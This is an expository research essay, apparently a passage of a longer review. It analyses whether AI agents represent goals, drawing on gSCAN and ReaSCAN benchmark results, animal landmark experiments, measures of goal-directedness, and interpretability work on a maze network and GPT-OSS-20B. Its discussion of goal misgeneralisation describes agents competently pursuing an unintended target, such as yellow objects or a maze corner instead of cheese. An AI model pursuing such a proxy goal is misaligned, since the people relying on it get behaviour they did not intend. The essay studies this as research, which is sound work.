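*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, a set of written commands paired with grids of objects. A typical command is "walk to the small red circle cautiously". In most tests, the model receives a 6-by-6 grid as a list of what each cell contains and must produce the entire sequence of moves. An answer counts only if every move is correct. The models learn by imitation from more than 300,000 examples.

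The generator chooses distractors based on the command. If the command names a colour and a shape, the generator creates an object for every other combination of colour and shape, then places half of them. If the command includes "small" or "big", the generator also places an object that differs in size from the target but has the same shape, and the same colour if the command names one.

Size is relational in gSCAN, since the same circle can be the small one in one grid and the big one in another. To test whether models learn this, Ruis and colleagues excluded from training every example in which a circle of size 2, on a scale from 1 to 4, was the target of a command containing "small". Training still included commands that called that circle "the green circle" or "the big circle". On the excluded examples, their baseline, a recurrent network combined with an image network, succeeded 35%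 of the time. When the command also named the colour, it succeeded 53% of the time, about what it would score by choosing at random between the two circles of that colour.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) later tried a transformer, a network whose attention layers combine information from different parts of the input, in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*. Their version used what they call cross-modal attention, which passes information in both directions between the words of the command and the cells of the grid.

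| What the test requires | Ruis and colleagues' baseline | Qiu and colleagues' transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of command (A) | 97.7% | 99.95% |
| Yellow squares described by colour (B) | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Red squares as targets (C) | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| Targets to the south-west (D) | 0% | 0% |
| "Small" for a circle of size 2 (E) | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| Pushing a heavy square (F) | 92.5% | 99.98% |
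| "Cautiously", after one example (G) | 0% | 0% |
| Pulling "while spinning" (H) | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| Longer sequences of moves (I) | 2.1% | not tested |

Most of the transformer's failures are in how to move rather than where to go. On G and H, it ended at the right cell in about 98% and 88% of tests. On D, it reached the correct row or column in 78% of tests but never reached both.

Its 99% on the size test is weaker evidence of relational understanding than it seems. Suppose the command "small" gives size 1 a weight of 4, size 2 a weight of 3, size 3 a weight of 2 and size 4 a weight of 1. An agent that approaches the circle with the highest total will then always pick the smaller of two circles. The only comparison it makes is between their totals, so a cue-approach rule whose weights depend on the command can pass the test without computing any relation between objects.

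### ReaSCAN's changes

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, identified several shortcuts in gSCAN. A model could ignore word order because each command described only one object. It could also often pass the tests of new combinations without using the combination. In the yellow-square tests, a model needed both colour and shape in only 62.7% of cases. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%.

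gSCAN's most important flaw for testing relational goals is that moving the other objects in a grid never changes which object is the target. gSCAN therefore has no equivalent of the circle's move in the example above.

ReaSCAN adds that dependence. Its commands describe the target through other objects that share its row, column, colour, shape or size, or through a box that contains it. They use up to two such clauses in training, as in "the red square that is in the same row as a blue circle and in the same column as a green cylinder". Four kinds of distractor make it harder to find the target without using the whole command:

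- Attribute-based distractors become the target if a model misreads one property, such as "circle" for "cylinder".
- Isomorphism-based distractors become the target if a model swaps the properties of two objects in the command, so they catch models that ignore word order.
- Relation-based distractors satisfy only part of the description. With two clauses, one such object might share a row with a blue circle but not a column with a green cylinder.
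- Random distractors fill in where the other methods do not apply.

Adding distractors makes it more likely that another object fits the description by accident. Wu and colleagues therefore represent each grid as a graph, with objects as points and their relations as links, and discard the grid if the command matches more than one target. Their coverage of distractors is still incomplete, because a full set for a two-clause command could exceed 600 objects and the grids contain at most 16.

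The choice of distractors made a large difference. Wu and colleagues tested a recurrent network adapted from gSCAN and a graph network that passes information between objects. They trained the models separately for each kind of command below and tested them on familiar command types.

| Commands | Recurrent network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| One relational clause | 61.3% | 97.2% |
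| Two clauses | 52.8% | 96.9% |
| Two clauses, random distractors only | 89.8% | 98.0% |

With random distractors, the recurrent network appeared to handle two relations well. Its score fell by 37 points when the distractors made both relations necessary for identifying the target, so much of its earlier success probably came from the target's own properties.

But the recurrent network must have used the relation in the clause, or something that often went with it, such as distance. Almost every one-clause grid contained a relation-based distractor, so a model that ignored the clause should have succeeded at most about half the time. The recurrent network succeeded 61.3% of the time.

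A model that used only one clause of a two-clause command would also succeed about half the time if one distractor satisfied that clause. The network's 52.8% fits this explanation, but its results varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 14.6 points), so the average may combine runs that learned different strategies.

### New relations and new combinations

Qiu and colleagues also built a set of about 260,000 examples based on relative position. A command might specify a blue square "next to" or "north of" a red circle. The distractors have the same size, shape and colour as the target, and some have reference objects of their own. If the command gives a direction, a distractor may share the target's reference object but be on a different side of it.

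In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) modified Qiu and colleagues' transformer. Their version, GroCoT, gives each grid cell a row and column number and processes the command and the grid partly separately before combining them. The table shows the models' results on the position commands.

| What training left out | Recurrent network | Qiu and colleagues' transformer | Same, without cross-modal attention | GroCoT |
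|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.5% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 99.9% |
| Red squares as target or reference | 40.1% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 98.6% |
| Green squares paired with blue circles | 86.1% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 99.9% |
| Yellow squares described as targets | 5.5% | 49.6% | 10.8% | 99.7% |
| Targets north of the reference | 81.4% | 59.3% | 86.3% | 99.5% |
| Targets south-west of the reference | 81.8% | 49.5% | 87.1% | 96.5% |

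Qiu and colleagues' transformer did much better on familiar relations than on new ones. It was correct about 95% of the time when the target was south or west of its reference, but only about half the time when the target was south-west. Without cross-modal attention, the model did slightly worse on the familiar directions and much better on the new ones. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the full model overfitted to some aspect of its training examples.

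On ReaSCAN, GroCoT averaged 82.2% across the seven tests of new combinations, compared with 40.4% for the recurrent network.

| What is new in the test | Recurrent network | Graph network | Qiu and colleagues' transformer | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "yellow square" (A1) | 50.4% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| Red squares as targets (A2) | 14.7% | 42.1% | 58.9% | 93.1% |
| The phrase "small cylinder" (A3) | 51.0% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 98.9% |
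| Two objects described together (B1) | 52.2% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 93.9% |
| "Same size as" with "inside of" (B2) | 39.4% | 52.8% | 59.3% | 86.0% |
| A third clause joined by "and" (C1) | 49.7% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| One clause inside another (C2) | 25.7% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 27.3% |

We can learn little about the models from their low scores on C2. Consider "the red square in the same row as the green circle that is in the same column as a blue cylinder". The green circle must be in the cylinder's column, but if "and" replaced "that is", the red square would have to be there instead. Sikarwar and colleagues found nothing in ReaSCAN's training commands that would teach a model this difference. When they changed the second "that is" to "and" in C2 commands, GroCoT gave the same answer 93% of the time. After they added nested clauses to training, the model scored 85.6% on commands with one more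 level of nesting than it had seen.

To check whether the models had trouble finding the target or walking to it, the researchers added the number of the target's cell to the command. GroCoT then scored 99.9% on every test. These benchmarks therefore measure how well a model finds its target and reveal little about planning a route through corridors.

Later work has solved most of the original problems. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) reports that a modular model from 2022 does well on gSCAN's two adverb tests. *Syntax-Guided Transformers* (2023) improved results on ReaSCAN's three-clause test by using the command's grammatical structure. *NeSyCoCo* (2024), which combines learned concepts with a symbolic reasoner, reports better results than earlier non-symbolic methods on the B and C tests, although its model only has to find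 the target. ReaSCAN is still useful for comparing designs, but a high score on it is no longer unusual.

### Robots looking for objects beside other objects

Relations are harder to use when a robot has to search for the objects first. PASTURE includes descriptions such as "house plant on a dresser near a spray bottle", which name what the target is on and, on average, about two objects near it. The best robot Gadre and colleagues tested found the target in 19.4% of runs with such descriptions. It succeeded in 26.7% of runs in a separate test in the same rooms, where it only had to find an object of a given kind. The extra words apparently made the target harder to detect, even though the robot could have ignored them.

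With a second object of the same kind in the room, success fell to 16.1%. By the calculation used earlier for appearance descriptions, a robot that ignored the relation and stopped at the first plant it found would score between 9.7% and 17.5%, so the result is not clear evidence that the robot used the relation. Its detector also processed one camera image at a time, so it could detect that a plant was near a spray bottle only if both were in the same image. In 2025, Glossop and colleagues ran "left of" and "right of" trials with wheeled robots, and the results were similarly inconclusive.

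### Moving an animal's landmarks apart

Animal researchers use a version of the relational test in which the goal is an unmarked place. Suppose researchers train an animal to find food halfway between two landmarks that are always 2 metres apart. The animal could learn to search at the midpoint, or 1 metre to the right of the left-hand landmark. If the researchers then move the landmarks 4 metres apart, the midpoint is 2 metres from each, so the two rules lead to different places.

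In 1986, Collett, Cartwright and Smith trained gerbils to find a seed at a fixed position relative to two landmarks. When the researchers moved the landmarks apart, the gerbils searched in two places, each at the trained distance and direction from one landmark. In 1996, Spetch, Cheng and MacDonald trained pigeons and people to find a goal in the middle of a square of four landmarks on a touch screen. When the researchers expanded the square, people generally chose the middle, while pigeons chose places that kept the trained distance and direction from a single landmark.

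The pigeons and gerbils had learned a rule that worked in training. The spacing never changed, so both rules led to the food every time, just as a yellow line rewards seeking yellow and seeking lines equally. The animals searched some way from the landmark instead of going up to it, so they were not using simple cue approach.

Varying the spacing between landmarks in training shows whether an animal is using a fixed distance from one landmark or a relation between the two. In 1997, Kamil and Jones trained Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store seeds in the ground, to find a seed halfway between two landmarks at several different spacings. The birds then searched near the halfway point at spacings they had not encountered before. A rule based on a fixed distance from one landmark cannot explain this, but a rule that compares two cues can. If the landmarks are identical, a bird could find the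 middle without remembering its location by moving along the line between them until both look the same size.

### A chain of cue detectors

An artificial agent could also solve a relational task by linking simple detectors. In the grid with two red squares, one detector marks every row that contains a blue circle. A second detector then scores each object by

$$V(o) = \phi_{\text{red}}(o) + \phi_{\text{square}}(o) + r(o)$$

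where $r(o)$ is 1 if the object is in a marked row and 0 otherwise. The correct square scores 3 and its double scores 2. When the circle moves, the mark moves with it, so the agent succeeds in both scenes.

Sikarwar and colleagues found that small transformers can learn something close to the first part of this chain. They removed the walking from the task, so the networks only had to pick out the right cell. A network with one attention layer and one head was enough for commands such as "red cylinder". Their analysis shows that each word in the command adds a large amount to the score of any object it matches, so a red cylinder receives two such amounts and a red circle only one. This is almost exactly the scoring rule for cue approach, with the command setting the weights.

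When the command described the target by its relation to another object, such as having the same colour, the network needed at least two layers. Sikarwar and colleagues suggest that each layer finds one of the two objects. They fully worked out the calculation only for the simpler task, so this explanation is plausible but less certain.

Success on a relational test therefore rules out reliance on a cue that belongs to the target alone, but the agent could still be following a chain of cues. Success also doesn't show that any state inside the agent specifies the goal. An agent with a permanent preference for red squares in rows marked by the circle would respond correctly when the circle moves, because the move changes what the agent perceives.

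One way to test for such a fixed preference is to change the request while keeping the scene the same. In the example grid, the circle shares a row with one red square and a column with the other, so replacing "row" with "column" changes which square is the goal without moving anything. The table shows which square each policy chooses.

| Blue circle | Request | Square nearest the circle | Chain fixed on rows | Chain set by the request |
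|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2, column 1 | same row | lower | upper | upper |
| Row 4, column 7 | same row | upper | lower | lower |
| Row 2, column 1 | same column | lower | upper | lower |
| Row 4, column 7 | same column | upper | lower | upper |

Only the last policy is correct in all four cases. Each of the others is correct in two, so an experimenter who tested only rows would give the fixed chain a perfect score.

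The policy in the last column is still a chain of detectors, but the request now determines which relation it looks for. If an internal state of the agent encodes that relation, and changing only that state sends the agent to the other square, then the state meets the working definition of a goal representation. The agent's behaviour in the four cases is consistent with such a state but is not enough to locate it.

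Longer descriptions can show how general the chain is. An agent with exactly two detectors can handle "the red square in the same row as a blue circle", but it cannot check whether that circle shares a column with a green cylinder. GroCoT scored 85.6% on commands nested more deeply than any in its training, which suggests a method that extends at least one step further, although a network with enough layers could contain a third detector.

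## Whether approaching a cue is itself a goal, and what internal evidence adds

An agent that heads for yellow in every maze, gets round the walls and stops when it arrives may have the goal of reaching something yellow. The term "goal misgeneralisation" supports this reading, since it describes an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing. Cue approach could be either the pursuit of an unintended goal or an alternative to having a goal, depending on what counts as a goal.

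On a predictive view, a system has whatever goal best predicts its behaviour. On an internal-state view, a system has a goal only if it contains a state that one can change without changing what the system perceives or how well it navigates. On a graded view, systems are more or less goal-directed, so whether the yellow-seeking agent has a goal doesn't need a yes-or-no answer.

### Whatever goal predicts best

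MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify the predictive view in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's choices. One assumes the agent pursues a given utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, with whatever level of competence fits best. The other is a random guess.

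In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model of imperfect pursuit is

$$P(\text{toward}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably the mouse picks the better option. The best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives exactly 80%. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's moves under this model, minus the same quantity for a coin flip:

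$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln\tfrac12 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

If the yellow block at the T-junction is equally often in each arm, the approach-yellow policy scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching yellow. The corridor policy scores 0 because it turns right wherever the block is. By the predictive view, therefore, cue approach counts as having the goal of reaching yellow, but a route habit does not. This view requires no access to the agent's internals, so it applies equally to rats, robots and people.

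But the approach-yellow policy also scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the block, as long as the block is yellow. Langosco and colleagues did separate colour from shape in their test. If we treat each run as a single choice, the 89% preference for the yellow gem over the red line gives a score of about 0.35 for seeking the gem. Seeking the line also scores about 0.35, because reliably avoiding an outcome scores the same as reliably pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure that would make the score for seeking the line negative.

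The score also depends on which mazes the agent faces. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a "true" goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after the environment changes, while a spurious goal predicts it only under the original conditions. They leave this idea to future work, but it fits the controls described so far. If an agent kept going to yellow things regardless of their shape or the instruction, then reaching yellow would be its goal on the predictive view.

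The score also depends on which outcomes the experimenter chooses to consider. The corridor policy scores 0 for reaching yellow but 0.69 for ending up in the right arm. If the utility functions are flexible enough, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by letting the experimenter exclude the agent's own actions from the outcomes.

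Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such choices make objective measurement impossible. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it later. Each extra condition produces another candidate goal, and they see no general way to choose among them. A score therefore describes how well a particular model fits the agent, not a property of the agent itself.

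Their argument is convincing against the idea of a complete description of an agent's goal, but less convincing against comparisons between two descriptions. "Seeks yellow" and "seeks the block" predict different moves once the block is blue, and which prediction comes true does not depend on the observer. An experimenter can settle any one comparison by building a maze where the two descriptions predict different moves, though no finite set of mazes can settle them all.

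### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Even a correct description of the goal may not predict behaviour in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where we observe it. They prove that we can only partly infer from its behaviour there what it will do elsewhere, because agents with different beliefs about how the world works can behave identically in the first environment.

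Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize the average outcome, which also depends on blood pressure. The question is what the AI will choose for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed but different predictions about these patients. The table gives the average outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

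| Treatment | Observed patients, both models | Patients on the second drug, model A | Patients on the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, while one with model B would switch to treatment 0. Observation still limits the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage, which must lie between −0.4 and 0.8 in any model that fits the data. Predictions become firmer when the condition that the change imposes was already common in the observed environment.

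This makes failures in mazes harder to interpret. If an agent has found cheese only near the top-right corner, it has no evidence about whether cheese elsewhere brings a reward. It might walk past a piece far from the corner because it doesn't want cheese, or because it wants the reward cheese brings but doubts that this piece will bring it. Its earlier behavior would be the same in both cases.

### A state that one can change on its own

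On the internal-state view, examining a network's internals could resolve such cases. The working definition of a goal representation fits this view because it requires an internal state that redirects behaviour when changed alone. MacDermott and colleagues accept that understanding a network's algorithm could reveal which outcomes it pursues, and that the findings could still hold when the environment changes. They still consider behavioural measures more practical for now.

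The view seems too strict. It implies that a creature that could only seek warmth, and did so ingeniously, would have no goal if nothing inside it could be set to "cold" instead. One reply distinguishes having a goal from representing it. On this account, the creature has warmth as its goal because of how it is built, but has no representation that specifies warmth as opposed to something else.

The scoring rule for cue approach is a harder case. If a programmer stores the feature weights in a list, moving the positive weight from yellow to blue redirects the agent without affecting its vision or path-finding. If stored weights count as a state, this agent meets the working definition, with "something yellow" as its represented goal. In a trained network, the connections that favour yellow might also detect it, so changing them would damage the agent's perception too. Whether cue approach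 involves a represented goal would then depend partly on how separately the preference is stored from perception.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

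The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it tested for a code shared by many separately trained networks, while the internal-state view requires only that each agent have some state that redirects it. Two agents could store "go to the ball" in unrelated ways and both meet that requirement. The networks also sorted data points instead of pursuing outcomes over time, and the classifier used their weights, not their activity while they worked.

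In another objection, they imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, the mouse can still be directed toward cheese, because the environment partly determines its goal. This description is reasonable while cheese is the only yellow thing around. If someone adds a lemon, "wants something yellow" better predicts where the mouse will go, and an appearance swap tests this case.

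### More or less goal-directed

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score places an agent's performance between random behaviour and the best it could do with the abilities it has:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_{\max} - R_0}$$

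Here $R$ is the agent's average return, $R_0$ is that of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is the best return possible at the agent's level of skill. A clumsy agent that does its best scores 1, which is far more than a skilful agent might score with half the effort.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but a single measurement had a typical error of 10%. Averaging nine measurements would reduce this to about 3%. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate one block's height, which showed how accurate it could be. The researchers then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had estimated every block's height that accurately.

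Most models fell short of their simulated performance, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of the task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies. Its main weakness is that combining subtasks may be a separate skill, and a model that lacks it would look unwilling.

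Different measures of how goal-directed a behaviour is can disagree. MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which goes to the cheese 80% of the time, gets 28% of the maximum MEG score. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, it scores 0.6 if it can always tell where the cheese is, because its average return is 0.6, compared with 0 for a random mouse and 1 for the best possible mouse. If its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time, it scores 1, because it is doing as well as that sense of smell allows.

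Neither measure shows whether the agent's goal is to reach the block or to reach something yellow. Everitt and colleagues take the goal as given and measure how fully the agent uses its abilities to reach it. An approach-yellow policy that performs perfectly in mazes with yellow blocks scores 1 for either goal. Treating goal pursuit as a matter of degree helps with agents that pursue a goal weakly or only in some situations, but it still requires a way to identify the goal.

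### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

The network that Mini and colleagues studied is a good test of all three views because it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese was in training. It is one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, each with the cheese placed within a different-sized region at the top right of the maze.

To find out what influences the choice, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression (a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) using three distances was more accurate. The table shows its accuracy with all three and with each one removed.

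| Distances used in the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, always predict cheese | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without path distance from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The network was more likely to go to the cheese when each of the distances was short. Using the distances together to predict its choice eliminated about 38% of the errors that the simple prediction makes, so the choice depends on the maze and is far from random.

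Path distance and straight-line distance to the cheese are hard to separate because they usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.886. This is why removing either one reduces accuracy so little. Experiments also provide evidence for the effect of path distance. Peli, who did the statistics for the paper, describes in a separate post how the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path while keeping straight-line distances fixed. These edits reliably made the network less likely to set off toward the cheese. Similar edits to the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

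The straight-line effect is also less secure statistically. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Peli found that removing this distance did not reduce accuracy, although the other main patterns reappeared. Mini and colleagues say only that their conclusions held on another dataset of that size. They also ran the regression on 13 of the networks, including this one. Longer paths to the cheese discouraged going to it in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance had the same sign in nine, was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. These regressions used only about 550 mazes each, and the method sets weak effects to zero, so a zero doesn't prove there was no effect.

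The dispute matters because a simple goal would explain an effect of path distance but not an effect of straight-line distance. Suppose the network assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and each value shrinks by 10% for every step needed to get there. If both values start at 10, cheese 5 steps away is worth 5.9 and a corner 10 steps away is worth 3.5, so the network goes to the cheese. Reducing the straight-line distance to the cheese without shortening the path changes neither value. Peli points out that a real straight-line effect would therefore be evidence against this utility function.

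Peli leans toward a different description, in which several heuristics compete and each has more influence in situations that resemble those where training rewarded it. A defender of the predictive view could look for a more elaborate utility function. In Peli's candidate, the network gains value at every step for being near the corner, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Peli doubts that this function would predict well but thinks it deserves a fair test. If only a very elaborate utility function fits, attributing a goal becomes less useful for prediction, and prediction was the reason for attributing one.

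On the graded view, the network is partly directed toward cheese. If a random policy reached the cheese in 10% of these mazes and a policy fully committed to reaching it succeeded in all of them, Everitt and colleagues' formula would give a score of 0.68. That score assumes the network could reach any cheese it sought. Because it trained only on cheese near the corner, it may lack some of the skill to reach cheese elsewhere as well as some of the inclination.

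### What the eleven channels carry

On the internal-state view, the question is whether anything in the network specifies the cheese or the corner. The 11 cheese-tracking channels are about halfway through the network, in a layer of 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out the 11 by eye.

They tested these channels by resampling, or replacing their values with values recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% figure understates how much the channels matter, because many cheese positions lie down the same branch and call for the same first move. Since some moves changed even when the cheese's position matched, the channels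 must also carry something besides that position.

Editing the channels directly had only a partial effect. In mazes without cheese, the team measured the probability of each correct step along the direct path to the edited square and took the geometric mean. Over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a 10-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour.

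The network was hardest to steer toward squares far from the route to the corner. Real cheese attracted it more strongly than any of the edits did, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

A channel with these properties could carry at least three kinds of information. It could mark where the cheese is, with later layers determining how the agent responds. It could mark the most salient place, meaning whichever one currently attracts the agent most. Or it could specify what kind of object the agent is seeking. Changing any of these could send the agent somewhere else, so we can't tell which one the channel carries just because editing it redirects the agent.

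An agent that follows requests would allow a decisive test. Suppose a block is in the left arm of the T-maze and a ball is in the right arm, and the agent turns left when asked for the block. The experimenter repeats this run but replaces the values of one channel with those from another run. The table shows which way the agent turns, depending on what the channel carries.

| Run that supplies the values | Where the block is | Most attractive place | Which object to reach |
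|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the block, objects exchanged | right | right | left |
| Request for the ball, objects not moved | left | right | right |
| Request for the ball, objects exchanged | right | left | right |

In the last row, for example, the ball was on the left in the run that supplied the values. The agent therefore goes left if the channel marks the most attractive place, but right, where the ball is now, if the channel specifies the ball. Each kind of channel produces a different pattern over the three rows, and only the pattern in the last column meets the working definition of a goal representation.

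Mini and colleagues' resampling resembles the test in the first row, since the goal stayed the same and only its location changed. A channel that encoded only "cheese" would have had the same value in both mazes, so copying it would have changed nothing. The 11 channels therefore carry a location or salience signal, possibly along with other information. Mini and colleagues could not run the tests in the other two rows on this network, because it takes no requests and never had a second kind of object to seek.

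Some of their results support the view that the channels encode the cheese's location. When an edit put a strong value at one spot in the channels, the network sometimes did not go there, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese. If the channels marked the place that most attracts the network, it should have gone to that spot. Later processing seems to determine whether the network moves toward cheese in a given place.

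The team also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the network less likely to seek cheese, often with the same result as hiding the cheese. Adding it did not increase cheese-seeking. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented a desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, so subtracting it probably removed the sight of cheese at a particular place instead.

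A similar vector for the top-right corner is a better candidate for a motivational state. Adding it drew the network toward the corner, and it often worked in other mazes. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going there. However, the corner is in the same place in all mazes of the same size, so transfer between them doesn't show whether the vector encodes the corner's priority or its location. Subtracting the vector also did not make the network less likely to go there, which is hard to explain if the vector simply sets a priority.

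### What probes found before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for similar information in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose attraction to keys they had tested. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the position of the goal, from a network's internal activity. They recorded activity at three layers, just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished.

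One probe predicted whether each square of the grid held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares in 11-by-11 grids, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. The neural probe correctly labelled between 83% and 99% of true goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled many of their neighbours as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in 15-by-15 grids. The activity therefore contained approximate information about the goal's location.

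Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They infer that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

In their figures for 7-by-7 grids, about 1.3% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map, while about 8.6% were optimal only in the real grid. In 15-by-15 grids, both shares were about 13%. The decoded map explained the model's moves worse than the real grid did in the small grids, and no better in the large ones. It may explain some mistakes, but the probe also introduces its own errors. Allowing up to 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal improved the match, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

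Reasoning changed what the probes could recover.

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the grid squares | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad map toward the choice of the next move. This is plausible, because by the end of its reasoning the model has usually settled on a move and needs the map less. Decoding the next move at that point therefore reveals a decision the model has already made, and gives little evidence of what it was trying to reach.

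Another probe predicted up to 10 moves at once, without using its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. From the activity before reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. From the activity after reasoning, it was better at sequences of up to four moves and worse at longer ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the activity before reasoning contains a longer plan.

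Random guessing is a weak baseline here because routes have regularities. Suppose the model continues in the same direction on 70% of its steps. A decoder that predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and then always guessed "same direction" would get five moves right in $0.415 \times 0.7^4 \approx 10\%$ of cases, even if the model had no plan. The true share of straight steps may be lower, but a baseline that uses such regularities would test planning more fairly.

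### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe can read information from a network that the network doesn't use. For example, a maze agent might have one internal number for the side the yellow object is on and another for the side the block is on, but always turn toward yellow. A probe could read the block's side perfectly from the second number, yet changing that number would never affect the agent's turn. As long as the block is yellow, the two numbers always agree, so we can't tell from the agent's success that it ignores the second one.

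Information can persist like this because a network has to carry its input forward to process it, and training may not penalise keeping information that is no longer used. A powerful probe can also work out an answer that the network never computed. The gap between the linear and neural probes could mean that this happened with the decoded maps, or equally that the model stores the map in a complicated form. Even when information does influence behaviour, something else can outweigh it. The robot arm's network used an object's current position, but the arm often reached for the old one.

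To test whether the model uses the encoded information, Arghal and colleagues ran it on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different first moves. Copying activity from one run into the other at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying activity at all layers together did change it, but only when they copied it at the grid text or immediately before the answer. When both grids required the same move, copying left the answer unchanged in all 144 control runs, so the procedure itself did not disrupt the model.

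They conclude that the model spreads the relevant information over many layers. This redundancy would explain why single-layer edits fail. If an agent keeps three copies of the goal's position and follows the majority, changing one copy has no effect and changing two redirects the agent. But changing one copy would also have no effect if the agent ignored all three, so the failure of single-layer edits doesn't show whether the information is spread across layers or unused.

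The success of the all-layer edits also does not show that the model used the position the probes decoded. Replacing the activity for the whole grid at every layer amounts to showing the model the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer may simply copy the other answer. Testing this would require removing or changing only the decoded position at every layer, then checking whether the model heads for the new position. Even that edit would change only the model's representation of where the goal is, leaving the goal itself the same.
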